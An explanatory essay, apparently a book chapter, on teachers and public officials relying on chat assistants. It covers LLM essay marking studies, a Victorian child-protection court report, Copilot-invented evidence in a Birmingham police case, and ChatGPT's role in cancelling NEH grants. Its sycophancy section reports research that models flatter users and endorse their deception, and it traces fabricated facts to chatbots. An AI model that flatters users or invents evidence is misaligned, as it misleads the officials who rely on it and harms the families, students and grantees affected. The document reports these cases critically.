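Teachers also ask chat assistants to judge the quality of students' work. In 2025 Anthropic analysed about 74,000 conversations with Claude from accounts with higher-education email addresses, using software to pick out tasks specific to educators. Developing teaching material made up 57% of them and assessing students 7%, or roughly 5,200 conversations. Anthropic classed 48.9% of the grading conversations as heavily automated, meaning the user handed over the task instead of working through it with Claude. It called this concerning because the 22 Northeastern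 University academics it surveyed thought grading was the task AI did worst.

We cannot tell from these figures what share of teachers do this, because Anthropic counted conversations, and one lecturer with thirty essays might account for thirty of them. The company did not publish the number of professors, and its data covered 11 days near the end of the academic year, according to the public radio station WYSU (2025). The sample left out schoolteachers, and Anthropic could not see how far Claude's answers influenced final grades. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) cite surveys and say that the most common way these systems are entering marking is through staff prompting general-purpose models directly.

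Anthropic's grading category combines written feedback with marks against a rubric, and teachers may find the two hard to separate. Students can use or ignore feedback. A teacher sees a draft mark and may change it, and a final mark goes on the student's record.

Suppose a lecturer has 60 essays to return by Monday and asks a chat assistant for comments. The comments have to fit the mark, so she asks it to suggest a mark too. She then reads each essay already knowing the suggested mark. If the assistant gave an essay 62, that looks about right to her, but 58 or 66 might have as well. By the fortieth essay she is reading the comments more closely than the essay. She could have changed any mark, but she never decided that the assistant should do the marking.

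### How closely models agree with examiners

The assistant's marks may be good. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had independently marked each answer. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction to mark it. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means identical marks, with larger disagreements counting more.

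| Subject | Agreement between the two examiners | Best model's agreement with the examiners |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Science | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other because each examiner is sometimes too harsh or too generous, and a marker close to the examiners' average avoids some of that variation. If we treat the English figure of 0.65 as an ordinary correlation between examiners and assume their errors are independent, a perfect marker would correlate at about √0.65, or 0.81, with each of them. The best model's 0.75 is therefore higher than the 0.65 expected from a second examiner but lower than the 0.81 expected from a perfect marker.

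Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, whose mock exams they used, and the English result rests on only eight questions. Still, many of the cheaper models did about as well as the best ones, so the result does not depend on picking one model that happened to do well. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) similarly found that models were about as accurate and consistent as human raters on Estonia's national essay exams. It recommended that people keep responsibility for the final decision.

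The results for university work were much less encouraging. Corsi and colleagues took 761 psychology assignments that staff at Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham had already marked for students' degrees, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them in March 2026. They used about a fifth of the assignments to choose prompts and the rest to test the models. Gemini matched the human marker's degree class most often at Cambridge, on 62% of the work, while the best model at Manchester Metropolitan, Claude, matched it on only 37%. The highest rank correlation between any single model's marks and the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, by GPT-5.4, and below 0.5 at the other two universities. Older studies of human markers found correlations from 0.47 to 0.93.

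All three models' marks bunched towards the low 60s. On average, they marked 11.6 points higher than staff on work that staff had marked below 50, and 11.9 points lower on work that staff had marked at 70 or above, which earns a First. A ten-point gap between two assignments in the staff marks shrank to 2.5 or 3 points in the models' marks.

Any second marker would narrow that gap somewhat. An essay that received 42 may deserve 47, so a fair second mark will tend to be nearer the middle. If two human markers correlate at 0.6 and spread their marks equally widely, a ten-point gap in the first set becomes six points in the second. The models shrank it to half of that or less, so noise in the human marks is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

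Asking another chatbot for a second opinion doesn't solve this problem. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, whereas Corsi and colleagues would have expected 19% if the errors were independent. A lecturer who checks Claude's mark against ChatGPT's may be reassured that they agree when both are too high or both are too low.

Several differences could explain why the GCSE results were so much better. Fox and colleagues used newer models, and many of their questions had short answers and a mark scheme that set out what earned each point. They also had two independent marks for each answer, while Corsi and colleagues had one moderated mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that models often came close to human levels of agreement on structured questions. Where human markers disagreed about the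 overall quality of a piece, a model could reproduce the general pattern of their scores without telling strong work from weak. The Estonian and GCSE English results are evidence against the claim that models can never mark essays, but they don't show that a model can mark essays for a psychology lecturer in Manchester.

### Marking the same work again

A lecturer might test an assistant by giving it the same essay twice, as Mumm did. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) separates agreement from consistency. Agreement is whether a model's marks resemble an expert's, and consistency is whether the model gives the same marks in a later session, which it can do even when those marks are wrong.

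Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. Gemini gave 99.4% of the assignments the same degree class all five times, Claude 98.2%, and GPT-5.4 only 86.7%. The researchers used settings chosen to minimise random variation, and a teacher using an ordinary chat window may not be able to control those settings. Gemini and Claude were no better than GPT-5.4 at marking the weakest and strongest work, so their consistency gives little reason to trust their marks there.

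The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy, more for some models than others. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 prompts, which varied in how much of the marking criteria they included, whether they told the model how marks were usually distributed, and whether they asked it to judge each criterion separately or choose a degree class first. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5.

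Supplying the university's full marking criteria did not improve any model's marking, and it increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 points. Telling the models that they tended to bunch marks in the middle and should use the whole scale did not help either. The best prompt also varied between universities, although the samples used to choose it were small. A lecturer therefore cannot assume that a colleague's successful prompt will work on her own course.

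### Differences between groups of students

The evidence on whether models mark some groups of students more harshly is weaker. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) gives a single example, in which ChatGPT scored an essay by an eight- or nine-year-old higher when the researchers attributed it to a "White" student than when they attributed it to a "Black" student. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes research in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's supposed race, social class or schooling. ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, so its results are poor evidence about the models teachers use now.

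Removing students' names may not be enough to keep their backgrounds from affecting a language model's marks. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that language models pick up clues about a writer's background from style alone. Corsi and colleagues found that measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the average of three models' marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Averaging exaggerates the difference, but each model's marks still depended on these features about three times as much as the human marks did. The models also gave higher marks for one set of features, related to sentence complexity and readability, that had no detectable effect on human marks.

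A student writing in a second language could lose marks this way for prose that a human marker would accept. This is an inference, because Corsi and colleagues measured features of the writing and did not compare groups of students. Fox and colleagues did not report results by ethnicity or first language either.

### Right on average, wrong at the boundary

A university might accept an assistant because its marks match the examiners' on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that examiners give only three different marks across 1,000 scripts. The assistant agrees with them on the 880 scripts with the middle mark, but gives the weakest 60 ten points more than the examiners did and the strongest 60 ten points fewer.

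| Examiners' mark | Scripts | Assistant's mark | If the pass mark is 50 | If the pass mark is 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 60 | 55 | Fail becomes pass | Still a fail |
| 58 | 880 | 58 | Still a pass | Still a fail |
| 75 | 60 | 65 | Still a pass | Pass becomes fail |

The average difference is zero, since 60 × 10 − 60 × 10 = 0. The assistant gives 88% of scripts exactly the right mark and puts all 1,000 in the right order, and its marks have a correlation of 0.97 with the examiners'. But every student who should have failed passes if the pass mark is 50, and every candidate who should have passed fails if it is 70, as it might be in a demanding professional exam.

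A wrong pass is also harder to discover, because the student has no reason to appeal. An examiner would have to look at the weakest scripts separately to find it. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, England's exam regulator, Williamson (2026) warns more generally that agreement with human marks is not enough to show that a marking system is valid.

### What the exam regulator permits

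Ofqual told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual (2024) explained that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that AI marking might be unfair because of bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency about how marks are decided. A better model could resolve the concerns about fairness, but using it as the sole marker would still break the requirement for human judgement.

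In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* repeated the rule. It described AI as promising for training markers and checking the quality of human marking, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". When Ofqual updated its wider policy on 16 July 2026, its notice said that the regulatory approach "remains the same" (in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*). Ofqual advises exam boards to use detection tools as sources of evidence in cases of suspected cheating, but not to decide a case on them alone, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

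The marking rule covers GCSEs, A levels and the other qualifications that Ofqual regulates, and it can apply to teachers as well as exam boards. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* tells schools and colleges that an assessor must be "a person", even when they do the marking themselves. The rule does not cover ordinary homework or university degrees, so a lecturer who lets Claude mark an undergraduate essay has to check her university's policy.

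The e-Assessment Association (eAA), a professional body for people who work in digital assessment, argues that nobody should require AI to be perfect when human markers tire and their standards drift. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of responses and referred uncertain cases to people. The GCSE results support the association's point about human inconsistency. But the worked example shows that an overall agreement rate can hide errors concentrated among the students closest to failing.

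The word "sole" also leaves unclear how much a person must do. An exam board could have an examiner mark every script before seeing the model's mark, or have the examiner approve a screen of suggested marks. Williamson treats how much human involvement accountability requires as an unresolved regulatory question, and notes that human review can use up the time AI marking was supposed to save.

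## Chat assistants in official reports, from child protection to policing

In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write an official report, which a court received as the worker's own assessment. A chat assistant's judgment is harder to spot in a report than in a suggested mark, which a teacher can see and disagree with. In a report, the judgment is spread through the prose, in what the writer puts first, leaves out or calls a strength.

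### The court report in Victoria

Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing investigates when someone reports that a child is at risk. If it decides the child cannot safely stay at home, it applies to the Children's Court, and the caseworker writes a report for the court on the risks, the family's strengths and what should happen next. In September 2024, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the state's privacy regulator, published *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*, which describes what went wrong with one of these court reports.

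The child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child, and the court had already made interim orders removing the child from their care. The caseworker's report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. But it later presented a sign of danger as a point in the parents' favour, by including the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" with which they had supported the child's development.

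The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week after the department submitted it, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers noticed the odd language and weak risk assessment and suspected ChatGPT. Other signs included American spelling, nonsensical sentences, and prose that was sometimes far too elaborate for the plain style the department requires.

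The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for example by turning dot points into full paragraphs. The worker denied entering personal information and claimed to have checked and corrected the output. OVIC rejected the denial on the balance of probabilities, partly because colleagues described a demonstration in which the worker typed in clients' names. The doll passage is strong evidence against the worker's claim to have checked the output.

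The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision by the department or the court. This finding is reassuring about this child, who was already out of the parents' care when a lawyer happened to read the report closely, but it is weak evidence of how a subtler distortion would affect a case if nobody reread the file.

### A hundred other cases

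Senior staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. In 100 of them, they found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. They judged that in none of these cases had it affected the assessment of risk as badly as the doll passage did, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

The true number could be well above or below 100. The reviewers looked for signs such as sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions, which are little more reliable than the "correct grammar" on Australian Catholic University's list. The unit's work also had wider quality problems, and reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a chatbot or a careless colleague had written a bad passage.

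One of the suspect passages describes a family home with empty pizza boxes, thick dust on the furniture, mildew on the bathroom walls and a "musty odor", in American spelling. OVIC did not establish whether a caseworker had seen any of this. If a chatbot had expanded a note such as "house very dirty", a magistrate would have read its invented details as an eyewitness account. Unlike the doll passage, which made the parents look better, this one could have led to a child's removal from the family.

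The department's logs showed that nearly 900 of its about 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The logs did not record what anyone typed. In April 2024, the department emailed those employees to ask how they used such tools. Ten replied, giving examples like translation and writing an Outlook macro.

In its formal response, the department accepted that it had breached the state's privacy principles but called the court report an isolated incident and said that staff use was not prolific. The department had no way of knowing whether these claims were true, although the visits alone don't refute them, since some staff were probably just curious. It also claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using AI to generate content for sensitive work, but OVIC had found that this happened with the court report.

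The worker started using ChatGPT, a free website, to tidy sentences, but it ended up supplying part of a risk assessment. Nobody at the department had chosen it for writing to courts. When the worker drafted the report, in or around September 2023, there was no specific rule about such tools. Guidance telling staff to avoid them for child protection queries came out on 25 October.

### How drafting changes a judgment

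Investigators could not see the worker's prompts, so any account of how the report came to describe the doll as a strength is an inference. OVIC explained it by saying that chatbots predict likely words and do not reason. That description fits 2026 models poorly, and a current model given both facts about the doll would probably detect the conflict.

Another possible explanation is the structure of these reports, which have a part for family strengths and protective factors. A worker who asks a chatbot to write that part from brief notes is asking it for strengths, and toys are an obvious one. If the notes mentioned a doll but left out what the father had done with it, even an excellent model would have produced a misleading paragraph.

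Most distortions would be harder to spot. Suppose a caseworker's notes record that a mother came to four of six supervised visits, that she blamed cancelled buses for the other two, and that her son cried when she left. One draft might read, "The mother attended most visits despite transport problems, and her son is clearly attached to her." Another might read, "The mother missed a third of her visits, and contact left her son distressed." Both would pass a quick check against the notes, but they point a magistrate toward opposite conclusions.

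Human writers also choose what to emphasize, but a caseworker who was in the room can base those choices on how the boy cried and can explain them under questioning. A chatbot's emphasis depends on the wording of the request and on its training, and the worker then approves the paragraph because it reads well and contains nothing false.

A small change in a request can change a chatbot's answer, as in the rewording tests described earlier. In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch tried prompts like those officials might write. In one test, researchers changed only which German politician the answer was meant for, choosing one from a different party. This reversed the chatbot's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. Other tests showed no such effect,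 and the experiment was too small to measure how often it occurs. Still, a caseworker who mentions in passing that the department is seeking a removal order could bias a draft without meaning to.

The magistrate receives a finished document with a caseworker's name on it. It carries weight because a trained person met the family and formed a view. The magistrate does not see the notes, the prompt or any rejected drafts, and so cannot tell which phrases reflect what the caseworker thought and which were merely left in.

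Another Victorian court has tried to deal with this. According to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI*, the County Court may direct people to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how they verified them. They are not allowed to use one AI tool to verify another's output. The rule is sensible, but it depends on someone suspecting AI use and on the writer remembering which sentences AI produced. As models improve, they will produce fewer passages as absurd as the one about the doll, so people will suspect AI use less often.

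### The blocking order and its expiry

OVIC found that the department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and secure. The security breach arose because entering case details into ChatGPT discloses them to OpenAI. OVIC decided that general policies on privacy and acceptable use of technology were not enough, and that even good guidance on AI would not be enough in child protection.

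OVIC therefore ordered the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for their work, and to block 15 of them from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. The list included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the writing assistant Grammarly. The department also had to watch for new tools and report to OVIC four times on how well the measures were working. The department could apply to lift the blocks early if it produced strong evidence of better safeguards. The order did not cover AI features built into common search engines.

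OVIC's case page showed no change to the order as of August 2026, and neither OVIC nor the department appears to have announced a replacement when the two years ran out in November. The department no longer has a specific duty to keep the blocks in place and report on them, but staff still face limits on using chatbots. The order set no end date for its instruction to staff, and the privacy principles behind it still apply. So does a statewide guideline on generative AI, which OVIC's *Question on notice*, a set of answers to a parliamentary committee in 2026, describes as drawing on OVIC's work.

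New software may offer a longer-term answer. Victoria's 2026–27 budget funds the design of a new case management system for child protection, according to iTnews' *Vic gov invests $106m in communities and families IT transformation*. If the department wants an approved drafting tool, it could test one in that system and record which words came from the model.

### The football ban in Birmingham

In England, a chat assistant's false statements entered police documents about a football club's supporters. Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council had convened a safety advisory group for the match, and West Midlands Police told the group they would prefer no visiting supporters. On 16 October the group advised Aston Villa not to give visiting supporters any tickets.

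In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted that a police document had cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place, and that the reference had come from Microsoft Copilot. The National (2026) reported that he had blamed AI for erroneous evidence "which partially led to the decision". *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, and a letter by Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, show that the sequence of events was more complicated.

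| October 2025 | What the police gave the group | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | Spoken briefing | Nothing material |
| 10th | Letter giving reasons for a ban | Inaccurate claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16th | Spoken briefing, after which the group advised the ban | The letter's errors did not recur |
| 24th | Written report for a fresh review | The invented West Ham match and further false claims, some of them AI-generated |

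The invented match reached the group eight days after the original ban, so it cannot have led to that decision. By then the government had objected to the ban and the group was looking at the evidence again, and the match may have helped keep the ban in place.

The letter of 10 October matters more because the group's chair received it before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee says that confidential evidence traced some of the key claims about Amsterdam to a Copilot query, but does not say which ones. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, attributes only the West Ham match to Copilot. He adds that the letter's errors must have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, although their colleagues did not repeat them on the 16th.

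One of the errors resembles the doll passage. The police report of 24 October described Maccabi fans throwing innocent members of the public into the river. Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report's version, whether Copilot or an officer produced it, presented Maccabi fans as the attackers in an incident where a Maccabi fan was the victim.

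Copilot probably did not cause the ban. The force had already changed its mind about allowing visiting supporters after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. On 9 October the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the force replied with the faulty letter. Both Cooke and the Committee concluded that the force suffered from confirmation bias, the habit of reading new information as support for existing beliefs. Officers looking for reasons to back a recommendation they have already made are unlikely to question those a chatbot supplies.

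Officers also made mistakes without a chatbot. They wrote that 5,000 Dutch police had been deployed in Amsterdam, a figure that Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told Cooke the number was 1,200. The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but some of the material in the report never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. Anyone checking a fixture list could have found in under a minute that the match was invented, because West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

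Even Guildford, the head of the force, did not know where the false match came from. On 1 December he told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through Google. Six days later he wrote to correct this. Another member of the force had meanwhile told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". The Committee accepted that Guildford had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him, but criticised him for not finding out. The officers' use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised.

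People can easily mistake Copilot for a search engine, because they type a question into both and get an answer that looks like a search result. This confusion suggests a weak point in Victoria's order, which blocked chatbots by name but exempted the AI in search engines.

The force apologised and said that it had always acted for the safety of all communities, with no intent of "deliberate distortion or discrimination", according to Black Country Radio's *Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in police chief*. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. The force also had credible intelligence of a threat to the visiting supporters, with some local people calling on others to arm themselves, but it put most of its emphasis on the threat from the supporters. Mahmood was the first home secretary in two decades to declare no confidence in a police leader,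 as The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reported. Guildford had left the job by the time the Committee published its findings in February.

### How common such use is

Both cases came to light through glaring errors, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Officials' chat logs are a better guide, and in parts of the United States anyone can request them as public records. A reporter in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of logs this way. Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* lists tasks found in the logs, including policy documents, responses to audit recommendations and replies to residents' emails.

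*GovChat*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, collects such logs on a larger scale, with 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026 obtained from 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. Policy analysis accounts for 651 threads (20.2%), contracting for 508 (15.8%) and public outreach for 319 (about 10%). Officials also used chatbots for routine office work, such as drafting emails. None of these categories amounts to having a chatbot sort people or projects outright, as American officials did with humanities grants in 2025.

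Of the legal citations that the chatbots generated, 19% were wrong. If errors were independent, a memo with five citations would contain at least one wrong one with probability

1 − 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.65

Errors tend to cluster, so the true share of affected memos would be lower. Some of the logs also date from 2023, when models were much worse. The 19% applies to what the chatbots wrote, before any official corrected it.

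*GovChat* also found officials delegating value-laden judgments to chatbots. Unlike a citation, such a judgment can't be checked by looking it up. If an official asks a chatbot how many families a shelter could house, a colleague can check the estimate. But whether to house them despite the neighbours' objections depends on how much weight each side deserves, and residents elected or hired people to decide that.

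Logs obtained through records requests are an uneven sample. They come from 15 jurisdictions that kept and released the chats, and a few heavy users could account for many of the threads. Chats on a personal phone or private account are easy to miss. Governments also tend to withhold or redact records about identifiable people, so conversations about a child at risk or a benefit claimant are probably the least likely to appear. The percentages therefore describe only this collection of chats, not the habits of American officials in general.

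The logs are even harder to obtain in Europe. New Scientist magazine got seven of a British minister's ChatGPT prompts through a freedom of information request, but the government rejected wider requests as "vexatious", AlgorithmWatch reports. The group asked Germany's digital ministry for its minister's prompts and learned that he had used no chatbots in his official capacity. He had told a newspaper that he often spent an hour or two a day using them to structure his thoughts.

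Surveys of organisations have a similar weakness. In 2024, 20% of Victorian public bodies told OVIC that they used generative AI, and 48% said they did not. The state government admitted that year that its organisations knew far less about individual employees' use than about official projects, so a department with 900 visitors to ChatGPT could honestly have answered that it was not using generative AI.

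### Time saved and what it is worth

The Victorian worker had good reasons for using a chat assistant. Child protection involves a great deal of writing, and turning dot points into paragraphs takes time away from families. There is also solid evidence that chat assistants speed up writing. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. It cut the average time by 40% and raised quality, as graded by other professionals, by 18%.

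Results from government offices are more mixed. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants with Microsoft 365 Copilot estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or more than two hours a week, enough for another home visit. But when Britain's Department for Business and Trade evaluated the same product, it found that staff summarised reports faster and better with it but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

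Measurements in social work itself are scarcer. English councils have tried tools that transcribe visits and draft case notes, but the savings they report rest largely on social workers' own estimates. Unlike the Victorian worker's method, these tools let someone check the draft against a recording of the visit.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of a risk assessment. A grader can judge a press release from the text alone, but one who hadn't read the rest of the file might have given high marks to the paragraph about age-appropriate toys. To test whether a drafting tool helps in child protection, a department could have caseworkers write reports from the same closed files with and without it, then ask experienced colleagues who know those files to count the risks each report omits or plays down. The department would also have to subtract the time spent checking the drafts from the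 time saved.

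## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

The officials in the American chat logs mostly used chatbots for drafting and research. In March 2025, two other officials used ChatGPT to sort research grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. By 3 April they had cancelled more than 1,400 of the grants, worth over $100 million.

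The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and seven grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the cancellations unlawful. Her 143-page ruling, McMahon (2026), *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so the steps from prompt to cancelled grant are unusually well documented.

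### The prompt

The two officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were in their twenties and had no experience in government or in awarding grants. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January to cut federal spending. Trump had also ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed.

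NEH staff had already rated each grant awarded since January 2021 low, medium, high or "N/A" for its connection with DEI and related subjects. Before he first met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had made his own list by searching the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorting the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

He then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to terminate among those that staff had marked "N/A". He gave it the short description of each project from the staff spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. The results fill about 1,160 rows.

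ChatGPT had no other information to work with. Fox and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites. Fox did not define DEI in the prompt, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Without a definition, nobody could have measured how often ChatGPT wrongly labeled a project as DEI, which is the false positive rate discussed earlier for AI-text detectors.

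| Project | Answer | Part of ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| History of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | Yes | The industry "influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics" |
| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Yes | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| Documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | Yes | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
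| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' service | Yes | Recognising them is "in line with the principles of DEI" |
| War literature for veterans and others in West Texas | No | "This initiative focuses on veterans" |

The first two answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. The Colfax answer at least identifies the film's subject. The last two rows show that ChatGPT could treat similar projects differently when one mentioned an ethnic group.

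The format of the prompt probably made the answers worse. A language model writes its reply in order, so unless it works through the question first, it answers "Yes" and then has to write an explanation that fits. The limit of 120 characters also left room for only about twenty words. ChatGPT didn't always keep to that limit, and anyone reading the spreadsheet could have noticed that the full answer about plastics runs to nearly 180 characters.

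### Who read the answers

Fox copied the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings, and sent the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that a chatbot had written the rationales. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate, and that some of the rationales made no sense.

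On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was only a tactic to speed things up. McDonald objected the next day, emailing Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

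DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. The letter that McMahon reproduces says NEH is redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. Brett Bobley, NEH's chief information officer, had helped compile the staff ratings, but he wrote to one grantee that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

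The agency's usual process was much slower. Outside experts assessed an application, staff made a recommendation, and a council of 26 private citizens reviewed it before the chair decided. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about 20 years, could remember the agency terminating only a couple of grants, and in the examples he recalled, the recipients had broken the terms.

The recipients had relied on that record. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had a $60,000 fellowship that required her to take leave from teaching. Three months into the year, she lost the part that had not yet been paid.

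### Sycophancy and leading questions

McMahon suggests why so many rationales were poor. She writes that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had therefore supplied them.

Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) traced it partly to training, because developers tune chat assistants on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

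This makes McMahon's suggestion plausible but still a conjecture in this case. Cheng and colleagues studied people describing their own conduct, who often hope for approval. Fox's prompt expressed no preference and asked for a factual answer. If he put each description into a new conversation, ChatGPT would have had no repetition to draw an inference from.

The words "at all" in the question may explain the answers as much as any guess at what Fox wanted. Almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture, identity or public access. The description of a whaling museum's new pavilion promised visitors an "inclusive" experience, and ChatGPT cited that as the reason for its "Yes". A literal reading of the question could have produced the same answer.

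Someone could have told these explanations apart by running the same descriptions twice, once for a user who hoped to cancel grants and once for a user who hoped to save them, but McMahon describes no such test. If the answers changed with the user's hopes, sycophancy would be the better explanation. If not, the question was too broad.

In either case the output is a poor decision input, and the precision formula shows why. Suppose that 20% of projects meet a careful definition of DEI, and that a neutral, well-defined question flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Precision is then

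0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

Now suppose that a leading question, or a model eager to agree, raises the two rates to 98% and 60%. The true flags have almost nowhere to rise, while the false ones increase sixfold:

0.2 × 0.98 / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

These rates are invented, but in general, the more a model's answers depend on what the user wants, the less the user can learn from them about the case. The answers also give written reasons that seem to come from somebody else, so an official who already has a suspicion may count it twice, once as their own view and again as the model's.

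### What the court decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds, and would not have needed a single foolish answer from ChatGPT for any of them.

DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave NEH's chair the power to make grants with the advice of the council, and it made what happens after an award depend on whether the recipient has complied with the award's terms. The president could not transfer the chair's power to DOGE by executive order. DOGE would still have lacked authority if Fox and Cavanaugh had hired a panel of historians to read every application.

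The cancellations also violated the First Amendment's free speech protections. NEH grants pay for scholars' own work, not for messages from the government, so officials may not withdraw a grant because they dislike the viewpoint they believe it expresses. The accuracy of the DEI label made no difference because officials had acted on it. McMahon also found it a violation to target grants because of their association with the Biden administration.

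ChatGPT's answers matter most to the ruling on equal protection, which restricts the government's use of race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested solely on such a characteristic. Fox endorsed some of them under oath. When asked why the Colfax documentary was DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." He also testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race. McMahon held that a chatbot's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in an official action.

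McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act. This was the claim aimed most directly at careless reasoning. She did not need to decide it, and recent Supreme Court orders had put in doubt whether her court could hear it. She criticized the tool scathingly, but she did not rule that an agency breaks the law by asking a chatbot to classify grants.

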